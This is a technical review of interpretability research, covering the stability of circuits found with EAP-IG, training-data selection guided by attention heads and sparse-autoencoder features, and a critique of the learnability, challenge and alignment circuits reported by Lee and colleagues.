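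Averaging over many inputs reduces this variation. If the coefficient of variation is 1 for single inputs, it is 0.1 for the average of 100 independent ones. But if many edges score close to the cut-off, small changes in their averages can still change which ones the circuit includes.

To see how much this matters, they made 100 bootstrap resamples of each dataset, each the same size as the original and drawn at random with replacement, and used EAP-IG to search for a circuit on each one. They did this for three tasks (indirect objects, subject-verb agreement and greater-than) and three models. The table shows the average Jaccard overlap between pairs of circuits.

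| Model | Greater-than | Indirect objects | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | – | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

The average overlap between circuits found on bootstrap resamples is 0.56. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring at least 0.8 before calling a circuit stable. Only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement meets this threshold, and its circuits in their other experiments on that task mostly had just one edge. Average overlap was higher for newly generated datasets (0.79) and paraphrased prompts (0.80). A bootstrap resample contains only about 63 percent of the distinct inputs on average, so part of the instability probably comes from having fewer examples.

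The circuits were also small and often unfaithful. On subject-verb agreement, the circuits from Llama-3.2-1B gave a different answer from the full model on 80 percent of inputs. Larger, more faithful circuits might be more stable, so these figures don't apply directly to every circuit found with EAP-IG.

The choice of settings also affected which circuit was found. On the greater-than task, two versions of EAP-IG applied to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct produced circuits with almost the same error (0.19 and 0.20) but few edges in common. One circuit had 28 edges and the other had 10, and they shared three, a Jaccard overlap of 0.086.

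Méloux and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the token embeddings of GPT-2 small at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The set of important edges changed with the amplitude, and the overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its average, at an amplitude of about 0.2. A likely reason is that weak noise slightly disturbs the representation of each word, while strong noise destroys it, so the two affect different parts of the computation. The experiment is directly relevant to utility circuits because Lee and colleagues also corrupt inputs with Gaussian noise.

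The value 0.2 probably has no special meaning for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, whose embeddings have their own scale. But a circuit found at one noise level may not reappear at another, so Méloux and colleagues recommend testing a range of levels.

### Mahale's 15,840 specifications

In the preprint *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about a model. He varied seven choices in the search for an indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, including the method, the ablation, the output measure and the prompts, using only options from published software. He fixed the plan in advance and ran 15,840 combinations. No circuit met the required threshold in 8,279 of them, which left 7,561.

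He then used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a short claim about where in the model the behaviour occurs and how many components it involves. The claims differed in 73.2 percent of pairs. The most common claim, at 41.1 percent, was that the behaviour occurs in the early layers and involves many components. The next, at 28.5 percent, was that it occurs in the late layers and involves few. Using the same output measure throughout lowered the disagreement only to 59.4 percent, and no other single choice made as much difference.

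The median Jaccard overlap between the edges of two circuits was 4 percent. The overlap was low partly because the circuits differed in size, from 10 to 10,000 edges. In almost a quarter of all pairs, one circuit had 10 edges and the other had at least 5,000, so their overlap could not exceed 0.2 percent even if the larger circuit contained the smaller one.

When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the claims differed in 27.5 percent of pairs, versus 42.3 percent for random circuits, so the circuits contain some stable information. Their claims differed clearly less often than those from random circuits at sizes up to 200 edges, but more often between 500 and 2,000. Random sets that large include edges from nearly every component, so they almost always lead to the same claim.

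Disagreement about edges or layers might not matter much if different circuits can carry out the same computation. Mahale cites a 2026 study by Bayat Makou and colleagues that found different circuits doing so when they varied the inputs but kept the task the same.

He checked this by comparing which examples each circuit answered correctly. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3 percent of examples, but circuits with the same accuracies would agree on about 59.7 percent by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Circuits that carry out the same computation should usually fail on the same examples, so this is evidence against the reply.

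The check is fairly coarse. The smallest circuits chose the right name about 51 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing, so one wouldn't expect their errors to match. Kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the largest circuits, whose low agreement is harder to dismiss because they were about 95 percent accurate. Still, one can infer little about a circuit's computation from whether its answers are right, and the ablation itself may cause some of the errors. Mahale tested only one model on one task and had not yet run a planned replication on Pythia-160m.

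### From correlation to a specific effect

The evidence for a utility circuit can be ordered from weakest to strongest by the alternative explanations it leaves open:

1. The circuit's activity correlates with the signal on new examples. The model may not use the information that produces this correlation.
2. Patching the circuit, or a gradient estimate of patching, changes the target of the search. That target may be a poor substitute for the signal, as the logit margin could be for learnability.
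3. The circuit reproduces the target with the rest of the model corrupted, and random sets of the same size do not. Other circuits may reproduce it equally well, and the intact model may not need this one.
4. Removing the circuit from the intact model changes the signal itself more than removing sets matched for size, layer and attribution. The circuit may still affect the signal only through the model's ability to answer.
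5. Removing the circuit changes its own signal while leaving accuracy and other signals largely intact, and removing another signal's circuit has the opposite pattern. The result may still depend on the sample, the noise level or the training run.
6. The same specific effect appears with new data, random seeds, noise levels and ablation methods, and preferably in a second model. For learnability, this means repeating the training run as well as the circuit search.

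## Choosing training data by its relation to internal heads and features, 2025 to 2026

Experiments from October 2025 to September 2026 gave mixed results on whether the best training examples for a task are those that strongly engage the components the model uses for it. The first methods that chose training data by looking inside the model assumed they are, since such examples seem to exercise the right part of the model. But an example may also engage those components strongly because the model already handles similar examples well and has little left to learn from them.

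### Scoring problems by attention

*CircuitSeer* looks for reasoning heads in a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, and uses them to choose fine-tuning data for other models. It takes the 300 mathematics examples on which the small model has the highest loss, disables one head at a time and measures how much the loss rises. It disables a head by making it give equal attention to the current position and every earlier one. It then keeps the 5 percent of heads that raise the loss most when disabled.

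The small model then reads each candidate problem without its solution. Let α_k be the total attention that token k receives from all n tokens, averaged over the selected heads. The score is the variance of this quantity across the problem:

S = (1/n) Σ_k (α_k − ᾱ)²

where ᾱ is the mean of the α_k. (The published formula adds up the attention that token k gives, which is always 1 and would make every score zero. The version here follows the paper's description in words.) A high score means that the heads concentrate on a few tokens, which the researchers take as a sign that the problem needs several steps of reasoning.

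The score also depends on length. Each token's attention weights sum to 1, so ᾱ is always 1. If every token attended only to the first one, α would be n for that token and 0 for the rest, and the variance would be n − 1. A long problem can therefore outscore a short one with equally concentrated attention. The method doesn't correct for this, and its highest-scoring examples averaged 3,393 words, compared with 2,551 for random ones.

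The researchers sampled 10 percent of about 196,000 examples, with each example's chance of selection proportional to its score. They fine-tuned four models on this sample. The table gives the average accuracy across nine mathematics tests.

| Model | Random 10% | Selected 10% | All the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 61.2 | 64.5 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 57.8 | 60.5 | 61.7 |
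| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 31.1 | 33.4 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.5 | 12.7 | 25.6 |

The selection beat random choice on all four models, by 1.2 to 3.3 points. It did less well against the full dataset, which gave better results on two models. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the full training run evidently went wrong, since the model scored 14.7 before any fine-tuning. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the selection beat the full dataset only because of one test, Kaoyan, where it scored 55.3 and the full dataset 39.2. Over the other eight tests, the full dataset averaged 66.3 and the selection 65.7.

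*CircuitSeer* also computes the score from all heads to check whether the choice of heads matters. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B this gave an average of 60.0, slightly worse than random data. That is some evidence for the selected heads, though the paper reports only one score per condition, with no spread over random seeds. A comparison with randomly chosen heads would be more informative. The paper has a column for this, but all nine scores are identical to those for randomly chosen data, so they can't count as separate evidence.

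Favouring low scores instead of high ones lowered the average to 57.2, as the assumption implies. But taking only the highest-scoring examples gave 62.8, worse than sampling in proportion to the score. These examples included a disproportionate number of Chinese school problems, and training on them gave better results than training on the sampled ones on two Chinese school examinations. Part of the score's effect may therefore come from the kind of problem it favours.

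### One feature and half the data

*From Insight to Action* makes the same assumption about sparse-autoencoder features. Its method, Interpretability-Guided Data Selection (IGDS), works as follows for mathematics:

1. Run an instruction-tuned model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Keep the features that are active at the last token of the prompt on most problems, for example 80 percent of them. In Gemma-2-2B, about 9 features in 10,000 remain.
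2. Amplify each remaining feature and measure the change in accuracy. A feature with activation a and direction d contributes a × d to the residual stream, and the intervention adds the same amount again. Keep the feature that helps most.
3. Score every candidate training example by this feature's activation at the same position, and fine-tune the base model on the top half.

In the second step, amplifying the best feature in Gemma-2-2B raised accuracy on the validation problems by 12 points, so the feature affects the model's answers and is not just correlated with correct ones. Only the fine-tuning experiment tests whether examples that activate the feature are good to train on.

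The paper's best-known result is a 17.4 percent relative gain for Gemma-2-2B from fine-tuning on the selected half of the data instead of the whole dataset. The gain is in pass@8, the share of problems for which at least one of eight attempts is right. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, pass@8 was 32.2 percent with all the data and 37.8 percent with the selected half, a difference of 5.6 points, or 28 problems. A random half gave 29.2 percent.

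The result for Gemma-2-2B on mathematics is also the exception. IGDS beat the full dataset in all nine combinations of three models and three tasks (mathematics, summarization and translation), but the relative gain was below 2 percent in seven of them. On mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B went from 45.0 to 45.8 and Qwen3-8B from 60.8 to 61.1. The researchers suspect that autoencoder quality explains the difference, since they had the best autoencoders for Gemma and had trained their own on only some of Qwen3's layers.

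The intervention seems to matter. Skipping the second step and scoring examples by all the frequent features lowered Gemma's result from 37.8 to 33.0. Replacing the frequent features with random candidates lowered it to 29.2, the same as for random data. But the method is sensitive to the number of features. Using the best three gave 37.2, and using the best five gave 31.8, slightly below the result for the full dataset.

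The best feature came first in three separate searches on different mathematics datasets, so its ranking is unlikely to be an accident of one dataset. But it may have more to do with stating a final answer than with working one out, because when the researchers amplified it, words including "answer" and "final" became more frequent in the output. If so, examples that activate the feature could help a base model mainly by teaching it to finish its solutions properly, which would raise its test score without improving its reasoning.

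### Whether features track reasoning

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested such interpretations. They selected features as many earlier studies had, by comparing activations on worked solutions with activations on ordinary web text, and took the 100 features with the largest difference for each combination of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted three of the words that most activated a feature into ordinary text. A feature that responds to reasoning shouldn't activate just because those words are present.

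Between 45 and 90 percent of the features in each combination responded at least weakly to the inserted words. Ma and colleagues took 248 of the features that did not respond and had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guess what each one detects and write counterexamples. Some counterexamples were texts without reasoning that should activate the feature, and others were paraphrases of worked solutions that should not activate it. None of the features passed this test. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of textbook problems.

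The test is strict because the language model had up to ten attempts to find counterexamples and also made the final classification. A feature that does track reasoning, but imperfectly, would also fail. Still, the test shows that a feature can separate reasoning from other text very well without representing reasoning.

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations while paying a penalty for every feature it uses. Suppose an activation on a worked solution has two parts of equal length. One is a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", which lies along a single direction with size 1. The other is everything that varies between solutions, spread over 100 directions with size 0.1 in each. In their simplified setting, the best sparse code minimises

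(h_i − z_i)² + λ|z_i|

for each direction i, where h_i is the true size and z_i the encoded one. The solution moves every h_i towards zero by λ/2 and sets it to zero if it is smaller than that. With λ = 0.4, the cue keeps a size of 0.8 and the other 100 directions all disappear. The code drops the whole second part, although it was as large as the first.

These results don't apply directly to the IGDS feature, which the researchers chose by frequency and intervention rather than by contrast with ordinary text. When Ma and colleagues amplified three of their own features in one model, accuracy on two difficult tests stayed the same or fell, whereas amplifying the IGDS feature helped. However, Ma and colleagues don't regard such a gain as proof of a reasoning feature, since simple changes to the wording of a model's output can raise scores on the same tests. They also leave open the possibility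 that reasoning is spread over many features.

A selection method can work without a reasoning feature. If worked solutions that contain "wait" happen to be good training examples, a detector for "wait" will select good examples.

### Problems that engage the heads least

In *CircuitLens*, Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption by training on the most engaging problems and on the least engaging ones. They used reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts at each problem, instead of fine-tuning on written solutions. The model learns only from differences in reward between attempts, so a problem contributes nothing to the update if all 16 attempts succeed or all fail.

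They looked for reasoning heads in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 784 heads, by setting one head's output to zero at a time. Unlike the search in *CircuitSeer*, theirs included a control. They measured the rise in loss on 50 olympiad-style problems (Δ_r) and on 50 trivial sums (Δ_t), and scored each head by

s = Δ_r − 0.5 × Δ_t

If disabling a head raises both losses by 0.10, the head scores 0.05. If disabling another head raises the first loss by 0.08 and leaves the second unchanged, that head scores 0.08 and ranks higher, although it matters less for the olympiad problems. Because the two effects correlate at about 0.75, the correction substantially changes the selection. Without it, the search would have kept only about 30 of the 46 heads it selected.

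Three searches with different problems had 47 heads in common. Chen and colleagues dropped one in the first layer that was extremely important for both kinds of problem, leaving 46. They measured a problem's engagement by taking each remaining head's largest output (by vector norm) at any token and averaging over the heads. Longer problems have more tokens and so more chances to produce a large output, and the raw score had a correlation of 0.57 with problem length. To correct for this, they fit a straight line predicting the score from the logarithm of the length and used only the difference between the actual and predicted scores, which lowered the correlation to 0.01.

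They ranked 17,186 problems by the corrected score and trained on different tenths of the ranking, using five random seeds for each. The full study has 58 training runs. The table gives average accuracy in percent on GSM8K, Minerva (undergraduate science and mathematics), two sets of competition problems and AIME, a harder competition. The last row shows results from training on the tenth that most engaged 46 random heads outside the chosen set, using three seeds.

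| Training problems | GSM8K | Minerva | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 81.20 | 16.18 | 37.76 | 66.80 | 11.46 |
| Random tenth | 83.82 | 19.63 | 36.75 | 69.12 | 16.50 |
| Most engaging tenth | 84.26 | 20.81 | 37.45 | 69.20 | 16.63 |
| Middle tenth | 83.52 | 20.88 | 37.87 | 68.52 | 17.08 |
| Least engaging tenth | 85.81 | 22.50 | 38.36 | 68.56 | 14.88 |
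| Most engaging tenth, random heads | 85.65 | 20.47 | 37.18 | 69.67 | 15.76 |

Training on the least engaging tenth of the data beat random selection by 2.0 points on GSM8K, 2.9 on Minerva and 1.6 on OlympiadBench, but did worse on AIME. Training on the most engaging tenth also did slightly better than random selection on the first three tests, so the results don't simply reverse the assumption.

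### How much rests on single runs

A large part of this advantage comes from one of the five seeds. With seed 31415, the model trained on the least engaging problems scored 89.99 on GSM8K, while the other four seeds gave scores between 83.70 and 85.97. Without seed 31415, the advantage over random selection falls to 1.0 points on GSM8K, 1.8 on Minerva and 1.0 on OlympiadBench. The advantage remains positive on all three tests when any single seed is left out.

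Chen and colleagues don't claim statistical significance. With five seeds, a test that randomly flips the sign of each seed's difference has only 2⁵ = 32 possible outcomes, so its two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/32, or 0.0625. Under a more elaborate model of the individual answers, the probability that the advantage is positive is 91.3 percent. These results are reasonable evidence against the claim that more engagement is better, but weaker evidence that less engagement is better.

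They repeated the experiment on the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with three seeds and got the opposite result. The most engaging tenth led on MATH-500, GSM8K and OlympiadBench, scoring 77.5 on GSM8K compared with 76.4 for random selection. But this reversal depends on a single run even more than the first result does. One of the three runs scored 82.41 on GSM8K. The other two average 75.0, while random selection with the same two seeds averages 76.8.

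Chen and colleagues suggest that the least engaging problems are unfamiliar to the larger model but still solvable, whereas the smaller model nearly always fails on them and so gets no signal. If they are right, the best level of engagement should shift gradually with model size, but they have not tested intermediate sizes. At 7B, all attempts received the same reward on about 28 percent of problems in the least engaging tenth, 40 percent of randomly selected problems and 44 percent of problems in the most engaging tenth. More usable problems might therefore explain some of the gain, but they can't explain all of it, because the middle tenth had an even lower share of same-reward problems (24 percent) and did no better than random selection on GSM8K.

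On a narrower collection of 8,523 olympiad problems, the most engaging, least engaging and random selections gave similar results. Chen and colleagues conclude that selection only helps when the collection is diverse. They may be right, but the experiment could easily have missed an advantage of 2 points, because there were only three runs on the least engaging problems and their results varied by about 3 points from seed to seed.

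### Random heads and disabled heads

It is also unclear how much the result depends on the 46 heads. Training on the problems that most engaged random heads gave 85.65 on GSM8K, better than the 84.26 from those that most engaged the chosen heads and almost as good as the 85.81 from those that least engaged them. The random-head runs had a standard deviation of 2.72 on this test, compared with 0.64 for the tenth of problems that most engaged the chosen heads. Chen and colleagues conclude that the chosen heads give a more consistent signal. However, the tenth that least engaged those heads, which produced the main result, had a standard deviation of 2.48, nearly as large as for the random heads.

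The control also doesn't match the main result, because it uses the problems that most engage the random heads, while the main result concerns the problems that least engage the chosen heads. The matching control, a run on the problems that least engage random heads, is missing. If those problems also beat random selection, the advantage would have little to do with reasoning heads, and might come from some general property of problems to which most heads respond weakly.

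After training, Chen and colleagues set the 46 heads to zero in two of the models, one trained on the least engaging tenth of the data and one on randomly selected data. The first model's advantage disappeared. But zeroing the heads also lowered the untrained model's accuracy on GSM8K from 81.20 to 0.23 percent, and between 73 and 88 percent of the models' outputs no longer contained a readable answer. The advantage may therefore have disappeared only because of a floor effect. Zeroing each of six random sets of heads from the same layers also reduced the advantage. Of the seven sets, the 46 heads had the largest effect on Minerva but only the third largest on GSM8K and OlympiadBench.

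Chen and colleagues describe their score as a predictive signal for selecting data and do not claim to have verified a reasoning circuit. Their experiments support that modest description. They show that the 46 heads are important for producing mathematical answers, but the same is probably true of many other sets of heads.

### Engagement and difficulty

Chen and colleagues found that their engagement score had little relation to difficulty. When the base model attempted 16,478 of the problems four times each, the score explained only 1.57 percent of the variation in success rates, less than the 4.36 percent that length explained. The least engaging tenth of the problems overlapped with the hardest tenth about as much as two random tenths would. Training on the hardest problems that the model could sometimes solve, or on the easiest ones, gave lower scores on GSM8K, Minerva and OlympiadBench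 than training on the least engaging tenth.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier findings that linear probes can predict difficulty from a model's hidden states and that particular heads respond differently to easy and hard problems. A probe separates easy problems from hard ones along a direction in the activations, while Chen and colleagues' score uses only the length of each head's output. For example, if a head outputs (3, 4) on an easy problem and (4, −3) on a hard one, a probe can separate the two outputs even though both have length 5.

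Neither the probing studies nor the comparison with success rates intervened on the model, so they do not show that an internal estimate of difficulty determines what the model learns from a problem.

### Which examples build a head

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan trace heads back to training examples and test the result by retraining on changed data. They mainly study induction heads. When the current token has appeared before, an induction head raises the logit of the token that followed it last time.

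Their estimate extends the one that TracIn uses. Let g be the gradient of the loss on a training example, and f a measure of how well the head does its job, in this case how much it directly adds to the logit of the correct token in repeated random sequences. The influence of the example on the head is

I = −gᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

where all gradients cover only the head's own weights. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how fast the slope of the loss changes as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse makes the estimated change smaller in directions where the loss curves steeply.

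Including H⁻¹ can change the sign of the influence. For example, a head might have two weights, with g = (2, −1) and ∇f = (1, 1). Without H⁻¹, the influence is −(2 − 1) = −1, so the example seems to harm the head. If H is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, the loss curves four times as steeply in the first weight as in the second. Then H⁻¹∇f is (0.25, 1) and the influence is −(0.5 − 1) = 0.5, so the example helps. The real H is far too large to invert, so Chen, Luo and Pan use an established approximation.

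They worked with the four smallest Pythia models, which have 14 to 160 million parameters and were trained on data whose order is public. For each model, they scored every example in the part of training when the heads appear. They then repeated that part, either ignoring the gradients of the most influential examples or inserting extra copies of them. In both cases they changed at most 10 percent of the examples.

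Removing the influential examples delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating them made the heads appear sooner. Removing or duplicating the same number of random examples had almost no effect. Chen, Luo and Pan found the same pattern for previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. Many of the most influential examples were highly repetitive text, such as XML, LaTeX and strings of meaningless repeated letters.

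Random examples are a fairly weak control, since a set of unusually repetitive texts differs from a random set in many ways. But there is also evidence that the effect is specific to induction heads. In the 14-million-parameter model, the most influential examples for different induction heads overlapped heavily, while those for other heads were largely different. Examples chosen for one induction head also affected the other induction heads about ten times as much as they affected the rest.

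The influential examples mostly affect how soon a head appears. The heads eventually reached similar strength with or without them, and induction heads kept developing even when the researchers ignored 95 percent of the examples in the critical stretch. The heads therefore seem to arise from the data as a whole rather than from individual examples.

Chen, Luo and Pan also had a language model describe the patterns in the influential examples and write programs that generate more text of the same kind. Adding this text raised the strength of induction heads at the end of the critical stretch by 10 to 16 percent in all four models. In the largest model, patterns from the smallest model raised the strength from 0.508 to 0.558, while patterns from the largest model's own data raised it only to 0.521.

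The result most relevant to data utility concerns in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text. Chen, Luo and Pan measured this ability by how much lower the loss is late in a long passage than near its beginning. In-context learning improved when they duplicated the influential examples and got worse when they removed them. This is consistent with the examples being useful because they build induction heads, but repetitive text might also improve in-context learning in other ways. Chen, Luo and Pan acknowledge that hidden common causes remain possible.

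### A useful score and a causal account

A selection score is useful if it picks data that trains better models than the alternatives with a similar amount of compute, regardless of whether it works because of reasoning heads, problem length or a preference for Chinese school examinations. The evidence needed to show this is also fairly simple. It consists of results from enough random seeds and comparisons with selecting data at random, by length and by difficulty.

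A causal account also claims that the choice of training data has an indirect effect on the trained model's accuracy, through the heads. The ablations in *CircuitSeer* and *CircuitLens* show that the heads affect the model's answers, and the training experiments show that the choice of data affects accuracy. These findings can both be true even if the heads play no part in making some data better than others.

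An experimenter could test the path by training on the selected and the random data twice, once normally and once with the heads' weights fixed at their initial values. If the selected data had an advantage of 2.0 points in normal training and 0.5 points with the heads fixed, about three quarters of the advantage would depend on changes to those weights. The experimenter would also have to fix an equal number of other heads from the same layers in separate runs, because restricting training anywhere might reduce the advantage. The chosen heads' outputs could still change, since their input comes from earlier layers that continue to learn.

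Disabling the heads after training, as Chen, Jiao and colleagues did, tests the same idea with less compute, but it destroyed the ability they wanted to compare. A milder test might replace each head in the trained model with its version from before training. That would undo what the head had learned while leaving the model able to answer.

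## The search for learnability, challenge and alignment circuits, 2026

Chen, Jiao and colleagues first found heads that help a model solve problems and then looked for training examples that engage those heads. Lee and colleagues instead started from scores for learnability, challenge and alignment, then searched the model for circuits behind each one.

### From scores to circuits

Their procedure has five steps:

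1. Fine-tune Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for five epochs on the 11,679 training questions of SciQ. Record an AUM, an EL2N (from the first two epochs) and a GradAlign score for every question.
2. For each score, put the top 15 percent of questions in one bucket and the bottom 15 percent in another. Each bucket holds 1,751 questions.
3. Make a corrupted copy of each question by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its token embeddings.
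4. Use EAP-IG with five steps to estimate how much each of the 84,715 edges affects the model's logit margin on the question. Take the absolute value.
5. Combine these values over all the questions in a bucket and keep the 250 edges with the highest totals, which is 0.3 percent of the graph.

Three scores with two buckets each give six circuits. The question about long-distance runners was in the high-EL2N bucket, so it helped determine the EL2N-high circuit.

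Lee and colleagues chose 250 edges because small circuits are easier to interpret and control. Rai, Geva and Yao note in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) that researchers more often add top-ranked edges until the circuit reaches a set level of faithfulness, generally at least 80 percent on held-out examples.

Lee and colleagues don't state whether they searched the model before or after fine-tuning. Their formula blends each edge's clean and corrupted activations, but they built on code from Hanna and colleagues, who blend the input embeddings, so it's unclear which method they used. The choice can greatly change the resulting circuit. On the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues found that the Jaccard overlap with their reference circuit was 0.57 with blended inputs and 0.10 with blended activations, with all other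 settings identical.

### Noise instead of a second question

Hanna and colleagues pair each clean input with a similar one that has a different answer, such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". Lee and colleagues use noise instead because a utility score describes a whole question, not any particular word in it. Noise also keeps the number of tokens the same, which EAP-IG requires.

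But noise disturbs everything in the prompt, including the instruction to reply with one letter. An edge that carries this instruction can score high under noise, though it would score near zero if the experimenter only swapped two answers. Mueller and colleagues point out that the choice of corrupted input largely defines the task under study. Here, the search compares a question the model can read properly with a blurred version of it, so it will favour edges that the model needs to read and answer any question.

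Two similar questions with different scores would make a better pair for this purpose. Replacing "momentum" with "humidity" would probably make the runners question easier, and patching between the two versions could show which components respond to the tempting answer. Making such pairs would take a lot of work, and measuring the AUM of the new questions would require training on them.

The strength of the noise is also hard to judge because Lee and colleagues don't report the length of the embeddings. Each embedding in this model has 1,536 coordinates, so the noise added to one token has a length of about 0.1 × √1536 ≈ 3.9. That could blur a word slightly or make it unrecognisable, depending on how long the embeddings are. The team also reports circuits for only one noise level.

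### The margin in place of the scores

As the target function for EAP-IG, Lee and colleagues use

T(x) = log p(right answer) − max log p(wrong answer)

where the maximum is over the wrong answers. Each log-probability is a logit minus the same normalising constant. The constant cancels, so T is the logit margin.

Their stated reason is that the utility scores are not differentiable with respect to activations. This is true of AUM, which isn't a function of any single set of activations. It is not strictly true of EL2N, which is a smooth function of the logits at a fixed checkpoint unless the error is exactly zero. One could also differentiate GradAlign at a fixed checkpoint, but this would take more computation.

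Using EL2N as the target would probably have changed little, however. When only two answers have any appreciable probability, the slope of EL2N at a margin of m is

−√2 e^m / (1 + e^m)²

This factor is the same for every edge, so plain EAP would rank the edges on any one question in the same order for either target. Only the weight of each question in the total would change. The factor's size falls from 0.35 at a margin of 0 to 0.025 at a margin of 4, so a question with a margin of 0 would count about 14 times as much as an easy one with a margin of 4.

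The substitution is more serious for alignment because the margin contains no information about the validation set. Two questions can both have a margin of 1 even if training on one would lower the validation loss and training on the other would raise it. The validation set affects the alignment circuits only by determining which questions go into the two buckets.

All six searches therefore use the same target and the same kind of noise, and differ only in their questions. They look for edges that matter for answering questions with high or low scores, but these may not be the edges that cause those scores.

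### Where the contrast enters

Lee and colleagues argue that comparing questions from the high and low extremes of the scores solves this problem, because it isolates the pathways behind differences in utility instead of just recovering the general mechanisms for answering. They call their method "contrastive by construction" and expect it to reduce the influence of components that all inputs share.

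But the procedure ranks edges within one bucket at a time and never subtracts one bucket's totals from the other's. Suppose a model has three edges with these invented attributions, and each circuit keeps two of them:

| Edge | High bucket | Low bucket | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Q | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| R | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Both circuits consist of P and Q. Neither contains R, the only edge that matters solely for high-scoring questions. Ranking the edges by the difference between buckets would have put R first. Lee and colleagues use such differences later, when they compare the finished circuits and filter training data, but those steps can't recover an edge that is missing from both circuits.

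The six circuits differ, so the choice of questions evidently has some effect. But circuits can differ for many reasons unrelated to utility. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four simple tasks, changing only the complexity, wording or subject matter, and compared circuits for 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit was also faithful on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one circuit was, and in 7 pairs neither was.

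One of these tasks lists objects in boxes and asks what one of the boxes contains. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. If the position of an object can change a circuit this much, so might the length or topic of a science question, or the letter of its right answer. If the model tended to choose B when unsure, questions with B as the right answer would have smaller early errors, and the two EL2N circuits might differ mainly in which letters they promote.

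### The absolute circuit performance ratio

To test a circuit, Lee and colleagues let only its edges process the clean signal and measure the resulting margin. They compare it with the margins of the full model on clean and corrupted inputs:

Abs-CPR = |T_circuit − T_corrupt| / |T_full − T_corrupt|

They call this the absolute circuit performance ratio. Mueller and colleagues' CPR averages faithfulness over many circuit sizes, but this measure is simply the absolute value of faithfulness at one size. If the full model has a margin of 3 on clean inputs and −1 on corrupted ones, the two ratios compare as follows:

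| Circuit's margin | Faithfulness | Abs-CPR |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −5 | −1 | 1 |

A circuit with a margin of −5 scores a wrong answer far above the correct one, yet it gets the same Abs-CPR as a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour exactly.

Lee and colleagues take the absolute value because they want to count both the components that help the right answer and those that hinder it. But they take it after the effects of different edges have already cancelled, so it doesn't achieve this. In an example where some edges in a circuit raise the margin by 6 and others lower it by 2, the net effect of 4 gives an Abs-CPR of 1. Leaving out the edges that lower the margin would raise the Abs-CPR to 1.5. A method can therefore score worse on Abs-CPR for finding edges that lower the margin, which is the same fault that *Correcting Gradient-Based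 Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* criticises in CMD.

The six circuits had a much higher Abs-CPR than random edge sets of the same size. Values were especially high for the GradAlign-high, EL2N-high and AUM-low circuits. Two of these three come from questions the model tends to get wrong, where the absolute value is particularly hard to interpret. On such a question, the margin might be −2 with the clean input and −0.5 with the noisy one, because noise reduces the wrong answer's lead over the right one. A circuit with a margin of 1 would then have an Abs-CPR of 1.5/1.5 = 1, even though it gives the right answer and the full model doesn't.

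As the circuits grew, Abs-CPR generally rose at first and then levelled off or fell. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the most relevant edges rank highest. That is plausible, but a circuit with every edge is the full model, whose Abs-CPR is exactly 1, so any value above 1 must eventually fall as edges are added.

Random sets of 250 edges are a very weak control here. A random edge can carry clean information only if other edges in the set connect it to the input, and that information must then reach the logits. The probability that a given edge is in the set is q = 250/84,715, or about 0.003. Heads have three inputs (query, key and value) and MLPs have one, which averages 2.85 per node over the 364 heads and MLPs. The expected number of unbroken chains from the input to the logits is then at most

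q (1 + 2.85q)^364 ≈ 0.06

So at least 93 percent of random sets contain no such chain. If Lee and colleagues evaluated circuits the same way as Hanna and colleagues, these sets have an Abs-CPR of exactly zero, and almost any set of edges that connects the input to the output would do better.

High faithfulness also doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using an equal mixture of additions and questions about boxes. The resulting circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 on the additions and 0.70 on the boxes. The circuit for additions alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one for boxes alone scored 0.12 on additions. The mixed circuit apparently combined two mechanisms, since 98 percent of its edges appeared in at least one of the separate circuits. A circuit for a bucket of 1,751 questions from different sciences could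 easily combine several mechanisms too.

Lee and colleagues don't report running each circuit on the opposite bucket, which would be a more informative test. If the AUM-high circuit were as faithful as the AUM-low circuit on low-AUM questions, there would be little reason to associate it with high learnability.

### Shared ends and different middles

The six circuits begin and end in similar ways but differ more in the middle layers. Information enters mostly through the value inputs of heads 6 to 11 in layer 0, passes through MLPs 1 and 2, and leaves largely through MLP 23, which feeds into the logits. In all six, value inputs account for most of the attribution to attention, followed by keys and then queries.

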